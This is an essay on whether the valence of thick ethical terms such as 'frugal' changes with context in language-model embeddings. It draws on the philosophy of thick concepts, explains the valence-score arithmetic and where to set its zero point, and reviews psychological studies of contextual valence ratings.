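# Testing whether a thick term's representation changes polarity with context in language models

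## Thick terms, contextual embeddings and the valence score

A thick term is a word that both describes and evaluates, such as "cruel", "generous" or "frugal". Someone who calls an act cruel says something about what the act involved and also condemns it. In some sentences the usual evaluation seems to reverse. "Frugal" is normally praise, but it is a complaint when said of a host whose guests are still hungry.

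Language models turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. We can therefore test whether the vector for "frugal" moves from a positive side to a negative side when the word is used to criticize rather than praise. Nobody appears to have published the full test on thick terms, though most of its parts exist separately in philosophy, psychologists' rating studies and experiments on models.

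### Thick and thin terms

Thin terms such as "good" and "bad" evaluate with little or no description, while thick terms such as "cruel" and "generous" both evaluate and describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains the difference through what each word rules out: cruel acts may all be bad, but a bad act that is merely careless is not cruel. In *Thick Concepts and Variability*, Väyrynen gives the descriptive side of "cruel" as taking pleasure in making others suffer, and of "generous" as giving of oneself.

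Philosophers disagree about how a thick term's evaluation relates to its meaning. The most widely held view is that the evaluation is part of what the word means, which would explain why it sounds contradictory to call an act "cruel and not bad in any way for it". Rival views hold that the word's core meaning is purely descriptive, and that the evaluation is presupposed or is something speakers regularly convey by using the word. Those views better explain how a speaker can complain that this year's carnival wasn't lewd and hope that next year's will be. The speaker makes sense, seems to use "lewd" literally, and condemns nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the issue the location question and leaves it open.

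Experimenters have tested how easily a speaker can cancel a thick term's evaluation, that is, add without contradiction that none was intended. In *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) report that the evaluation is harder to cancel in negative terms such as "rude" or "cruel" than in positive ones such as "friendly" or "compassionate". If models learn the same pattern from human text, context should change the valence of "frugal" more easily than that of "cruel".

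The test checks only whether the evaluation read off a word's vector changes sign with context. The location question can't be answered from the vector, because the vector for one use of a word can reflect both what the word means and what a speaker would convey by using it there, and nothing in the numbers distinguishes the two.

"Valence" means how positive or negative something is. Psychologists mostly use the term for pleasantness, which the large lists of rated words record. This test instead needs the evaluation a word conveys. The two often agree, but "funeral" is unpleasant without criticising anyone. *Thickness is more than affective valence*, a study of English, Dutch and Italian words, relies on this difference when it compares thick terms with plain descriptive words of similar pleasantness. Below, "valence" means the evaluation conveyed, except when discussing rating lists.

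### One vector per position per layer

The sentences "They paid off the house early because she was frugal" and "The guests went home hungry because she was frugal" share a word type, the dictionary entry "frugal". Each sentence contains a separate word occurrence, which is a single use of that type.

A static embedding is a single fixed vector for the type. Older systems such as word2vec stop there, so "frugal" gets the same numbers in both sentences. A transformer, the standard design for large language models, only starts there. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, lay out the steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up the static embedding of each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. In each layer a mechanism called attention adds to the vector at one position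 a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions. A small network then transforms each position's vector on its own, and its output is added in too. In simplified form the mix at position i is

a_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j

where x_j is the vector at position j and the weights α_ij add up to 1. The more alike x_i and x_j are, the larger the weight. (Real attention multiplies the vectors by learned matrices first, so the model can learn which words should draw on which.) Every layer thus yields one new vector for every position, and that vector is the contextual embedding of the word occurrence. Some of "hungry" can end up in the vector for "frugal" simply because that is how the machine works.

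In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, the sum covers only the current position and earlier ones, which is why both example sentences put the words that indicate polarity before the thick term. In "She was so frugal that the guests went home hungry", the model computes the vector for "frugal" from only the first four words. The vector would be the same at every layer if the sentence ended instead with "that she paid off her house". BERT-family models use context from both directions, so they don't have this restriction.

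The input to the stack is usually called layer 0. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which matches brain recordings to vectors from the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B, relies on the fact that layer 0 depends only on the word's identity, while layer 20 also depends on the preceding text. But the tokenizer splits "corkscrew" into three pieces, and the study takes the vector at the last one, "crew", which at layer 0 contains no information about corkscrews. A rare thick term could have the same problem.

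Static embeddings already carry some valence. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 static vectors of the model RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters and compared them with human pleasantness ratings. In 27 clusters, the ratings had a distribution that would almost never occur by chance. In one cluster, centred on words like "horrible" and "disgusting", 322 of the 340 rated words scored below 5 on a nine-point scale. So "frugal" probably enters the first layer with a somewhat positive or negative valence. Its vector at that point is the same in every sentence, apart from any position information the model adds. RoBERTa also stores separate vectors for a word with and without a capital or a preceding space, so the target word should have the same form in both sentences.

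In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much the layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 change a word's vector from one sentence to another. The average cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) between occurrences of the same word fell in the upper layers of all three models. On average, a single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variation among a word's occurrences. But "the", "of" and "to" were among the words whose vectors varied most, even though their meanings hardly vary. Finding a different vector for "frugal" in each sentence is therefore not evidence that its evaluation changes, and such evidence has to come from movement along a particular direction.

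The valence score also has to be computed from more than one layer. *Where meaning lives* (2026) reports how well 58 word properties could be read from each layer of ten models, and the final layer was not the best for any property in any model.

### The valence score

Suppose that in some layer the vectors of positive and negative words separate along a line. That line is the valence direction, v. There are several ways to learn it; the simplest takes some seed words of undisputed valence and subtracts the average vector of the negative ones from the average of the positive ones. The valence score of word w in context c is then

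s(w,c) = (h − m)·v / |v|

Here h is the word's vector in that context at the chosen layer, and m is the zero point. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and |v| is the length of v. The score measures how far the occurrence lies from m along v, and it is positive on the good side.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that projections of 44,728 single English words onto a valence direction of this kind correlated with human ratings at up to 0.71, at layer 6. However, that result is for words on their own, and the test concerns words in sentences.

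This example shows the arithmetic with invented two-entry vectors, though real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. Let v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and m = (2, 2). Let "frugal" have the vector (4, 3) in the sentence about the house and (3, 0) in the sentence about the guests.

House: ((4, 3) − (2, 2))·(3, 4) / 5 = (6 + 4) / 5 = +2

Guests: ((3, 0) − (2, 2))·(3, 4) / 5 = (3 − 8) / 5 = −1

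The score drops by 3. Any change in the score between contexts is a valence shift. This one is also a polarity flip because the score crosses zero.

Moving the zero point m can remove the flip even if the model, the sentences and the direction v stay the same. The scores are +4 and +1 with m = (0, 1), and −1 and −4 with m = (3, 5), so neither choice gives a flip. The shift is 3 every time because m cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A flip appears only if m lies between the two occurrences along v. Anyone who reports a flip, rather than just a shift, is therefore also making a claim about the zero point.

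The formula can also include a scale. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of score to study how a model's components respond to two different instructions. It subtracts a reference mean from an activation, projects the result onto a direction of length 1, and divides by the standard deviation of the reference projections. The division never changes the sign, but it gives different layers a common unit. The direction, mean and scale stay fixed across the two instructions. A valence test also needs to keep them fixed across the sentences it compares, because a change in the zero point could produce a flip by itself.

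### Where to put zero

There are three obvious candidates for m. The table continues the invented example, with positive seed words that average (3.5, 4) and negative ones that average (0.5, 0).

| Zero point | m | House | Guests | Sign changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the seed words | (2, 2) | +2 | −1 | Yes |
| Corpus mean | (0, 1) | +4 | +1 | No |
| "Frugal" in a neutral sentence | (5, 1) | +1 | −2 | Yes |

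The midpoint is the easiest to interpret, because a positive score means that the occurrence lies nearer, along v, to the positive seeds than to the negative ones. It is less clear that the midpoint is the right border between positive and negative. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026), a statistics paper about separating two groups by a single score, shows that for normally distributed scores the midpoint is the best cutoff when both groups are equally spread out and equally common. Otherwise the best cutoff moves toward the group that is less spread out or less common. In the paper's example, moving it cut the error rate from 18.5% to 13.0% without changing the direction. In the invented case, the seed averages score +2.5 and −2.5. If the two groups are equally common but the negative seeds have a standard deviation of 2 and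 the positive ones of 1, the best cutoff is about +0.57, so an occurrence that scored +0.4 from the midpoint belongs on the negative side. The hungry guests' score of −1 would still be negative with this cutoff, but a score close to zero might change sign.

The corpus mean is the average vector over a large body of text. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that model activations are usually offset from the origin in a consistent direction, and subtracts the mean to correct for this. This offset can be so large that, as Ethayarajh found in GPT-2's last layer, the vectors of two random words point in almost the same direction. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) cites later work in which this crowding peaks in the middle layers of left-to-right models. Because it varies by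 layer, each layer needs its own m. The usual method, according to the textbook chapter *Masked Language Models*, is to subtract the corpus mean and then divide each entry by its standard deviation. Anyone who does the second step must learn v from vectors treated the same way.

The average word needn't be neutral, however. Of the 8,751 vocabulary entries that Grindrod and Grindrod could match to a pleasantness rating, 5,398 were rated 5 or higher. A corpus of cheerful product reviews might lean further toward pleasant words. When scores are measured from a corpus mean, a mildly positive occurrence can therefore score negative because it is less positive than the average for that corpus.

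Using the word's own vector in a neutral sentence as the zero point removes whatever is specific to "frugal" and constant across contexts. The sign then gives the direction of the shift from that baseline, rather than whether the evaluation is positive or negative. In the table, neutral "frugal" is already at +1 from the seed midpoint, so a lukewarm sentence that left it at +0.5 would score −0.5 from its own baseline even though the evaluation was still positive. This zero point is therefore good for measuring shifts but poor for detecting flips. It also assumes that a neutral sentence exists, which is doubtful for words that normally evaluate wherever they appear.

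Arithmetically, the seed midpoint is the natural choice for claims that a term's polarity flips, provided that the flip still appears under reasonable changes to the seeds and the cutoff.

### What a change of sign could mean

Suppose the score for "frugal" falls from +2 to −1, and the zero point is sound. The interesting explanation is that the word's evaluation changed, so that the vector at that layer represents her thrift as a fault. If so, the score should drop more for "frugal" than for a non-evaluative comparison word, such as "Danish", in the same place.

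A less interesting explanation is that the vector for "frugal" picked up the tone of the sentence. Attention adds information from earlier words, and "hungry" is an unpleasant word. If "hungry" contributes −2 along v, the score for "frugal" falls from its neutral +1 to −1 without any change in how the model treats thrift. The risk may differ between models. Ethayarajh found that in BERT, words in the same sentence have more similar vectors than random words do, but that in GPT-2 they don't. However, those comparisons used whole vectors, and a shift along a single direction could flip a score while barely affecting overall similarity.

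The direction v may also have been wrong. If it was learned from pleasantness ratings, it may track how pleasant the scene is, and going home hungry is unpleasant whatever one thinks of the host. A direction that works in one layer can also fail in another. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports a valence axis in two open models that correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.83 in the best layers but did not keep a consistent direction from layer to layer. Anchor words, whose valence nobody disputes, can be used to check the direction. If "kind" and "nasty" no longer get scores with opposite signs when they replace "frugal" in the sentence about the hungry guests, the negative score for "frugal" isn't reliable evidence of a negative evaluation.

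## The frugal college master and other examples of reversal

The host with the hungry guests resembles a former Master of the philosopher Simon Blackburn's Oxford college. Blackburn wrote in 1992 that critics condemned the Master as frugal, "a fatal flaw in someone whose main job is dispensing hospitality". Some philosophers use this and a few similar examples to argue that evaluation isn't part of what thick terms mean. Väyrynen collects the examples and argues that they can't settle the question. They are also the obvious source of sentences for testing a language model, though several are unsuitable.

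### The Variability Argument

Väyrynen sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Thick terms convey positive evaluations in some contexts and negative ones in others (the Variability Claim).
2. If they do, those evaluations aren't part of what the terms mean (the Link Claim).
3. The evaluations therefore come from how people use the terms.

The case for the second premise is that a word's meaning should stay the same across its literal uses in normal contexts. Something red all over can't also be green all over in any context. Likewise, if "frugal" meant in part that a person is good in some way, every literal use should imply something good about the person. But the Master's critics used the word to imply something bad, and they made perfect sense.

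Defenders support the first premise with examples, and Blackburn also pointed to tone of voice. Davis (2022), in *Thick concepts and reasons for action*, illustrates Blackburn's point with a small, delicate cup. In a museum, "dainty" praises the cup, but someone who wants a big morning coffee can say "the cup is dainty" with disappointment. Because tone changes the attitude so easily, Blackburn thought there are no thick concepts, only descriptive words that people tend to say with a certain attitude. Text doesn't carry tone of voice, so a test sentence for a language model has to convey the disappointment through context.

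For the first premise, Väyrynen excludes non-literal uses, such as irony, and uses that merely classify, as when a historian reports that a regime's cruel practices provoked a rebellion. The positive and negative evaluations must also come about in the same way. Suppose someone calls a reality-show contestant deceitful and thereby suggests that she could win. If the condemnation comes from the meaning of "deceitful" but the listener only infers the praise, the example doesn't support the premise.

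### "Too tidy" and "not lewd enough"

R. M. Hare observed in 1952 that "tidy" and "industrious" are normally used to commend, yet we can say "too tidy" or "too industrious" without irony. Blackburn imagined someone worrying that a carnival was not lewd enough, although "lewd" is normally used to condemn. Väyrynen replies that "too" and "not enough" themselves reverse the usual evaluation, because each brings in its own standard of comparison.

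Let d(x) be the degree to which x has some quality F. Then, roughly:

x is F: d(x) ≥ the threshold for counting as F

x is too F: d(x) > the most that some purpose allows

x is not F enough: d(x) < the least that some purpose requires

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a party is loud at 70 decibels or more, that a baby can sleep through anything up to 75, and that noise keeps the neighbours awake from 90. A party at 80 decibels is then loud, too loud for the baby, and not loud enough to keep the neighbours awake. The word "loud" means the same thing throughout. Similarly, if Michael is too industrious to have time to visit the wineries of Bordeaux, he is more industrious than he could be and still have time to go.

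More of a good quality can be worse for a particular purpose. This undercuts a reply a defender could make, that if tidiness were good by definition, more of it could never be a fault. In Väyrynen's example, a commander rejects a soldier as too courageous for a camouflage mission that suits cowards, then picks him for the real mission because he is so courageous. The same is true of thin terms. A wine can be too good to cook with, and Satan might find his own deeds not bad enough. If phrases like these were evidence that "tidy" has no fixed valence, they would also be evidence that "good" has none, and neither Hare nor Blackburn could accept that.

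The reply succeeds, and it also rules out these phrases as evidence of a polarity flip in a model. In "too tidy", the word "too" comes right before the target, so attention can add information about it to the vector for "tidy". People often use "too" to complain, so the valence score might fall for that reason alone. "Too good" is a useful control, because if the score for "good" falls as far as the score for "tidy", the modifier probably explains the drop. "Not lewd enough" has an extra problem. A left-to-right model processes "lewd" before it reaches "enough", so "not" is the only one of the two modifiers that can affect the vector for "lewd".

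### Examples without modifiers

Blackburn's example of the frugal Master works without a modifier, as do three others that Väyrynen discusses. One is Matti Eklund's version of the carnival example, where the complaint is simply that the carnival wasn't lewd. In another, Hare imagines someone agreeing that an act was cruel and adding "that's just what made it such fun". The third is Jonathan Dancy's remark that wiping a sweaty torturer's brow can be considerate without being any better for it.

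Unlike the other examples, Dancy's is about whether an act is good, not what a speaker conveys by calling it considerate. *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends the view that a quality can count in favour of one action and not of another. In his example, a torturer's other activities prevent considerateness from giving anyone a reason to wipe the torturer's brow. Väyrynen notes that a speaker could call the act considerate to criticise someone for helping the torturer, but could also do so without conveying anything positive or negative. Most readers would probably hear faint praise or none, so the score should move toward zero without crossing it.

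Hare's example is doubtful for another reason. The speaker might be a sadist or be enjoying revenge for an undeserved slight. Either way, the remark recommends the act, but readers may still hear "cruel" as a condemnation that the speaker doesn't mind. That would fit the finding that negative thick terms are harder to cancel than positive ones, which *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, another experimental study, also reports.

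Philosophers invented most of these sentences, but Cepollaro (2018), in *Negative or Positive?*, takes one from the Corpus of Contemporary American English. A woman gives a man a quick kiss on the cheek, and he complains, "That was a little chaste." "Chaste" is usually praise, but here it is a complaint. However, "a little" often signals a complaint by itself, as in "a little loud", so a test sentence should leave it out. Davis suggests "extravagant", which is usually a criticism when applied to spending but can be praise for the costumes in a Christmas pantomime. Väyrynen also mentions a plea not to change "this beautiful and brutal game", from a discussion of concussion in American football. "Brutal" may be praise there, but the positive tone of the nearby word "beautiful" could easily affect the vector for "brutal".

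Several of the original examples also put the thick term before the context that reverses it, so a left-to-right model processes the term without that context. Hare's speaker says "cruel" before mentioning fun. In Blackburn's sentence, the hospitality comes after "frugal", and the main cue before "frugal" is "condemned", which could lower the score by itself. "Dispensing hospitality is the Master's main job, and this Master is frugal" avoids both problems.

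### The claret and the rival explanations

Väyrynen nicknames the Master "Tweedy" and uses two replies to show what "frugal" conveys about him. Suppose people are discussing how well Tweedy does his job, and one says that he is frugal. A colleague could reply, "Yes, but the claret is abundant and fine," which can grant that Tweedy is frugal while rejecting the criticism of his hospitality. Another could accept the criticism by replying that yes, the claret has got worse and there isn't enough of it to make anyone stop caring.

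The replies that sound natural are therefore an imperfect clue to whether "frugal" is praise or criticism. "Yes, but the claret is abundant" could also follow praise of Tweedy's thrift, if the speaker wanted to keep anyone from suspecting that it had spoiled the dinners. The replies can help people judge what "frugal" conveys, but they can't change the word's vector in a left-to-right model because they come after it.

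Any theory of thick terms has to explain the original complaint and both replies. On the pragmatic view, "frugal" only describes, and listeners work out the evaluation from the situation. "Strenuous" works like this, since a strenuous hike may be good or bad depending on what the hikers want. Where everyone expects a Master to be generous, calling him frugal suggests a fault. The praise that "frugal" usually conveys is a default that comes from habit. Väyrynen's later theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is a view of this type. It holds that the speaker normally takes the evaluation for granted rather than making it the main point of the remark.

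Cepollaro objects to the view that a word's evaluation comes entirely from context. Suppose one person calls an act courageous, another replies that it was reckless, and both words describe the same thing, a willingness to do something dangerous. If context alone supplied the evaluation, listeners couldn't tell which speaker approved, but they can. The objection works against that view, but it is weaker against one that allows each word its own habitual association, because that association would also tell listeners who approves. The two words also may not describe the same thing, since "reckless" suggests that the person ignored the danger.

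Semantic invariantism is the view that a thick term's valence is a fixed part of its meaning. On this view, "frugal" always means something positive, and Tweedy's critics convey a criticism that goes beyond what the word means. In one version, the built-in praise concerns Tweedy as a person, so the same thrift can still make him a bad Master. Invariantists can also hold that Eklund's speaker may be using "lewd" to mock prudish people. They therefore reject the first premise of the Variability Argument.

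Semantic contextualists accept the first premise but reject the second. How tall someone must be to count as "tall" depends on context, but the word still has a meaning. They think the valence of "frugal" can also depend on context and still be part of its meaning.

A more modest proposal is that only the description varies. "Smart" can mean book smart or street smart, and "frugal" might refer to the college's total spending in one conversation and its spending on guests in another. The evaluation would then depend on which kind of spending was meant. Alternatively, context may add details that the word leaves out, just as we understand "I have had supper" to mean supper tonight. If Tweedy travels a long way to buy good claret cheaply, his frugality needn't make his guests worse off. Both proposals leave open whether evaluation is part of the word's meaning.

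Inseparabilists hold that no analysis can split a thick term into a descriptive part and an evaluative part, but this doesn't settle whether the term's valence can change. Dancy, an inseparabilist, thinks it can. For him, understanding "lewd" means knowing the range of attitudes that go with it. The word may express disapproval, the view that lewdness is just what the occasion calls for, or a mixture of titillation and embarrassment. The mixture would be a problem for a test with a single valence direction, because strong positive and negative parts could cancel out and give a score near zero, the same as for no evaluation.

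### What a flip would leave open

Each view can explain whatever result the full test would give with good controls, whether or not the score for "frugal" flips in the sentence about the Master.

| View | If the score flips | If the score stays positive |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | The vector reflects what the speaker suggests | The vector reflects the habitual praise, and the suggestion shows up elsewhere or not at all |
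| Invariantist | The speaker's criticism outweighs the word's built-in praise | The vector reflects the fixed meaning |
| Contextualist | The word's meaning has a different valence here | The model hasn't learned how the valence depends on context |
| Dancy's inseparabilism | The context calls for a different attitude from the word's range | The model hasn't learned the full range |

A flip would be evidence that the evaluation conveyed by "frugal" varies, and that the model had learned this from text. But the first premise of the Variability Argument also requires the praise and the criticism to arise in the same way, which a valence score doesn't show. The second premise is about what belongs to a word's meaning, so no measurement of valence bears on it directly.

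Comparing layers does not settle whether the positive valence of "frugal" belongs to its meaning or comes from its use. A positive vector at layer 0, where the word's vector is the same in every sentence, fits both views, because the model learned that vector from text in which people mostly use "frugal" as praise. The pragmatic view would therefore predict a positive starting point too. A flip in a late layer does not settle the question either, because nothing guarantees that a model processes meaning before it processes what speakers suggest.

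We would therefore learn more from the test about the model than about which theory of thick terms is right. Väyrynen thinks certain disagreements are better evidence about the theories. For example, some people who reject the Protestant work ethic refuse to call anyone lazy. Others might call the same people lazy as everyone else does, but mean it as a compliment. If they share a concept with people who use the word as a criticism, the evaluation doesn't seem essential to that concept.

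Disagreements of this kind also affect the human ratings. If half the raters hear "lazy" as a compliment in some sentence and half as a criticism, the average is close to zero even though nobody finds the word neutral. Researchers should therefore look at the spread of the ratings as well as the mean.

### Which examples to use

The table gives versions of the examples with the important context before the target word. The expected ratings are guesses, on a scale from −3 (clear criticism) to +3 (clear praise).

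| Sentence | Usual valence | Expected rating | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensing hospitality is the Master's main job, and this Master is **frugal**. | Positive | −2 to −1 | Yes |
| She wanted a big mug for her coffee, and the cup was **dainty**. | Positive | −1 | Yes |
| He was hoping for a passionate kiss, and the one he got was **chaste**. | Positive | −2 to −1 | Yes |
| A Christmas pantomime needs costumes that are **extravagant**. | Negative | +1 to +2 | Yes |
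| The carnival was fun but it wasn't lewd. I hope next year's will be **lewd**. | Negative | +1 to +2 | Yes, scoring only the second "lewd" |
| What made the prank such fun was that it was **cruel**. | Negative | −2 to 0, with disagreement | Only as a hard case |
| Wiping the torturer's brow was **considerate**. | Positive | 0 to +1 | Only to test whether praise fades |
| His desk is too **tidy**. | Positive | −1 for the phrase, unclear for the word | Only as a control, with "too good" |
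| The carnival was not **lewd** enough. | Negative | −1 for the phrase, unclear for the word | No |

Raters must judge the word rather than the situation. The man who wanted a passionate kiss is disappointed whatever word he uses, so raters should be asked whether he uses "chaste" to praise or criticise the kiss.

Each usable sentence also needs a partner in which the word has its usual valence and little else changes. For "frugal", the partner could be "Paying off debts is the Master's main job, and this Master is frugal", with an expected rating of about +2. This pair has an advantage over the sentences about the house and the hungry guests. Hospitality is pleasant and debts are not, so the tone of the sentence alone should make the score for "frugal" higher in the hospitality sentence, whereas a change in the word's evaluation would make it lower. The carnival sentence lacks this advantage,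 because "fun" and "hope" would raise the score for "lewd" even if the word's evaluation stayed the same.

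## Human ratings of a word's valence in its sentence

We need people to read each sentence and rate how positive or negative the target word is as used there. These contextual valence ratings would replace the guessed ratings for "frugal" and the other examples, and we would also use them to judge a model's valence scores. Psychologists have published valence ratings for tens of thousands of English words, but raters for the largest sets saw each word on its own.

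### Why lists of rated words aren't enough

Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, report valence ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. "Vacation" averages about 8.5 and "rapist" about 1.3. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, gives scores for 55,001 English terms, of which 10,073 are phrases. Online workers rated how positive or negative the feelings often associated with each term are, from −3 to 3, and each term's valence score averages about eight answers. Mohammad measured agreement by splitting the answers for each term into two random halves, computing a score from each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. The average correlation over 1,000 such splits was 0.99.

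People therefore agree closely about words on their own. But a list has only one rating for "frugal", so it predicts no change in valence between the sentence about the Master's debts and the one about the Master's hospitality. Mohammad also told raters to consider a word's predominant sense, which steers them away from the unusual uses this test is about.

Two other features of the instructions would cause problems if we copied them. First, the examples of positive feelings include pleasure, goodness, superiority and health, so the answers mix pleasantness with evaluation. Second, raters had to pick the answer that most English speakers would agree with, which is sensible for a dictionary-like list but would hide real disagreement about whether "lazy" is a compliment in a particular sentence.

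A language model could do the rating more cheaply. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) uses ChatGPT-4o to rate the valence of phrases. Such ratings would be a poor standard here, because the rating model and the model being tested could agree only because they make the same mistake about "frugal".

### Soccer and suspense

At least two studies have compared ratings of the same words with and without context. Braun, Goudbeek and Krahmer (2020), in *Affective Words and the Company They Keep*, used sentences from a collection of texts about soccer. People's ratings of words differed significantly when they saw the sentence, and these in-context ratings better predicted the valence of the whole sentence. The researchers also tested four existing word lists, and the most accurate were those that people had rated with some sensitivity to context.

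This result could mean that the raters picked up what the words meant in soccer, where "clinical", for example, is high praise for a striker. It could also mean that they let the tone of the sentence influence their ratings of the words, which would be the human counterpart of the problem with attention, where "hungry" gets into the vector for "frugal". Either would improve accuracy at predicting sentence valence, so that accuracy doesn't show which happened.

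In *The Impact of Context on Affective Norms*, Delatorre, Salguero and colleagues (2019) gave raters an imagined situation instead of a sentence. They asked 206 students at three Spanish universities to rate 1,034 Spanish words as if each belonged to a scene of suspense, in which a threat is about to harm a victim. The students could imagine a different scene for each word. The researchers then compared these ratings with earlier Spanish ratings of the same words without context.

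| Valence on the 1–9 scale | Words rated without context | Words rated in a suspense scene |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (below 4) | 399 | 379 |
| Neutral (4 to 6) | 277 | 485 |
| Positive (above 6) | 358 | 170 |

The number of positive words fell by more than half, but the number of negative words hardly changed. Most of the movement was toward the middle of the scale. The average rating fell by only 0.11, while the range shrank from 1.11–8.54 to 2.03–7.75. A few words changed polarity. "Army" was negative without a context but scored 6.05 in the suspense scenes. Delatorre and colleagues group it with words for ways of controlling a situation. "Diploma" dropped from 7.46 to 4.75, which is below the scale's midpoint of 5 but still in the neutral band. Counting flips in human ratings therefore also requires a zero point.

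Across all the words, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.826, but a correlation can miss flips altogether. If suspense had lowered every rating by exactly 3 points, the correlation would have been 1, yet every word that started between 5 and 8 would have crossed the midpoint. A high correlation between a model's scores and human ratings across many words therefore isn't evidence that the model gets the flips right. To test that, we have to compare the same word in different sentences.

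The contextual ratings were also better at predicting how much suspense 25 objects caused in a short story and in a 3D environment. The best model based on them explained 70.8% of the variation, against 36.2% for the best model based on the old ratings. But the best contextual model used arousal (how exciting something is) and dominance (how much in control it makes people feel), and adding valence barely improved it.

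The suspense study shows that context can change ratings on a large scale, although part of the difference may come from using different raters. It doesn't show that the words' evaluations changed. No speaker was using "army" to praise or criticise anything, and people can find a cake less pleasant when a murderer is in the house without thinking the cake itself is worse.

### Three questions about "frugal"

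The psycholinguist van Berkum (2018) calls word valence a "fuzzy concept", and a rater who is simply asked for the valence of "frugal" in a sentence could reasonably answer any of these questions:

- How pleasant is the word "frugal"?
- How pleasant is what the sentence describes?
- Does the speaker praise or criticise someone by using the word?

The answers can differ a great deal. The ratings below are invented, on a scale from −3 to +3.

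| Sentence | Word's pleasantness | Sentence's pleasantness | Praise or criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying off debts is the Master's main job, and this Master is **frugal**. | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Dispensing hospitality is the Master's main job, and this Master is **frugal**. | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| The factory closed and everyone lost their jobs, but luckily the couple were **frugal**. | +1 | −2 | +2 |
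| The hotel had lovely rooms and a beautiful garden, but the cook was **frugal**. | +1 | +2 | −2 |

Only the last column, the speaker's evaluation, measures what the test is about. The word's pleasantness stays the same across sentences if raters think of "frugal" in general, as they would for a word list. In the factory and hotel sentences, the sentence's pleasantness has the opposite sign from the speaker's evaluation. A rater who gives "frugal" a −2 in the factory sentence has probably rated the closure.

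Sentences like these can therefore catch people who answer the wrong question. Mohammad used a similar check for the word list. About 2% of the questions had answers fixed in advance, and anyone who got fewer than 80% of them right was excluded. People also received immediate feedback on half of those questions, which would help here because raters need some practice with the distinction. But the checks should use words other than the targets, because otherwise the researchers would be training people to give the ratings the study hopes to find.

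Raters could be asked, "By calling the Master frugal, does the speaker praise or criticise the Master?", with zero for neither. They should also be able to answer "both", since a zero could otherwise mean either no evaluation or a mixture. Ideally, each rater would see "frugal" in only one sentence, because someone who sees both the sentence about debts and the one about hospitality may guess the purpose and exaggerate the contrast. A separate group can rate how pleasant the sentences are, so that we can later check whether the model's scores follow the speaker's evaluation or only the tone.

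Human ratings of the word itself are necessary even if a model already matches human ratings of whole texts. *Lost in transmission?* (Braun, Goudbeek and Krahmer, 2022) compared people's annotations of emotional words with an automatic analysis. The automatic analysis gave levels of positivity and negativity similar to the human ratings, but it relied on fewer and different words.

### Pleasant words that don't praise

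"Sunny" is pleasant without praising anyone, just as "funeral" is unpleasant without criticising anyone. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2024) call adjectives like "sunny" value-associated, meaning that they go with things people like but describe rather than evaluate. They try to separate these adjectives from evaluative ones, such as "courageous" and "awful", by looking at how writers use the modifiers "truly" and "really".

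*Thickness is more than affective valence* tests the difference more directly. It compares thick terms with descriptive terms carefully matched for pleasantness, using three tasks: judging whether a speaker can take back an evaluation, filling in a missing word, and naming the words that another word brings to mind. Thick terms still differed from descriptive ones, which should not have happened if pleasantness were all that mattered.

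An earlier conference paper, *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022), reports that pleasantness ratings and the words that appear near a term in large bodies of text both reliably predicted how easily people could take back a thick term's evaluation. This is compatible with the later finding, although it seems to point the other way. Among thick terms, pleasantness may help predict which evaluations are hard to take back, while a descriptive word that is just as pleasant still behaves differently.

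The 2022 result is also a reason for caution in interpreting models' scores. If the words that usually appear near a thick term are enough on their own to predict much of how people treat it, a model could learn a good deal about the term's typical evaluation without learning whether a speaker is using "frugal" to praise or to criticize in a particular sentence. It would therefore be unsurprising if a model gave "generous" a high score and "cruel" a low one. Sentences that reverse the usual evaluation are more informative, because the words that usually appear near the term predict the wrong answer.

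### Taking back praise and criticism

Willemsen and Reuter (2021) provide the most detailed evidence about taking back an evaluation, in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*. They analysed answers from 779 native English speakers, who read sentences such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy" and rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). The thick terms were six opposing pairs, such as "rude" and "friendly" or "cowardly" and "courageous". Some participants saw them applied to a person's behaviour and others to a person's character.

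For comparison, other participants saw speakers take back something that follows from a word's definition, or something that listeners would only infer.

| What the speaker takes back | Example | Mean contradiction rating |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a definition | It's a couch, but not furniture | 7.33 |
| Criticism from a negative thick term | "Rude" | 7.29 (behaviour), 7.21 (character) |
| Praise from a positive thick term | "Friendly" | 5.98 (behaviour), 6.22 (character) |
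| A suggestion that listeners usually infer | Zoe ate some of the cookies, and maybe all | 3.04 |
| A suggestion that depends on the situation | The chocolate is good value, but we needn't buy it | 2.70 |

Taking back the criticism in "rude" sounds about as contradictory as saying that a couch isn't furniture. Taking back praise sounds less contradictory, though still much more so than taking back an ordinary suggestion. Willemsen and Reuter call the gap between positive and negative terms a polarity effect. (They think their results modestly favour the view that evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning, but they grant that some rival views could also explain them.)

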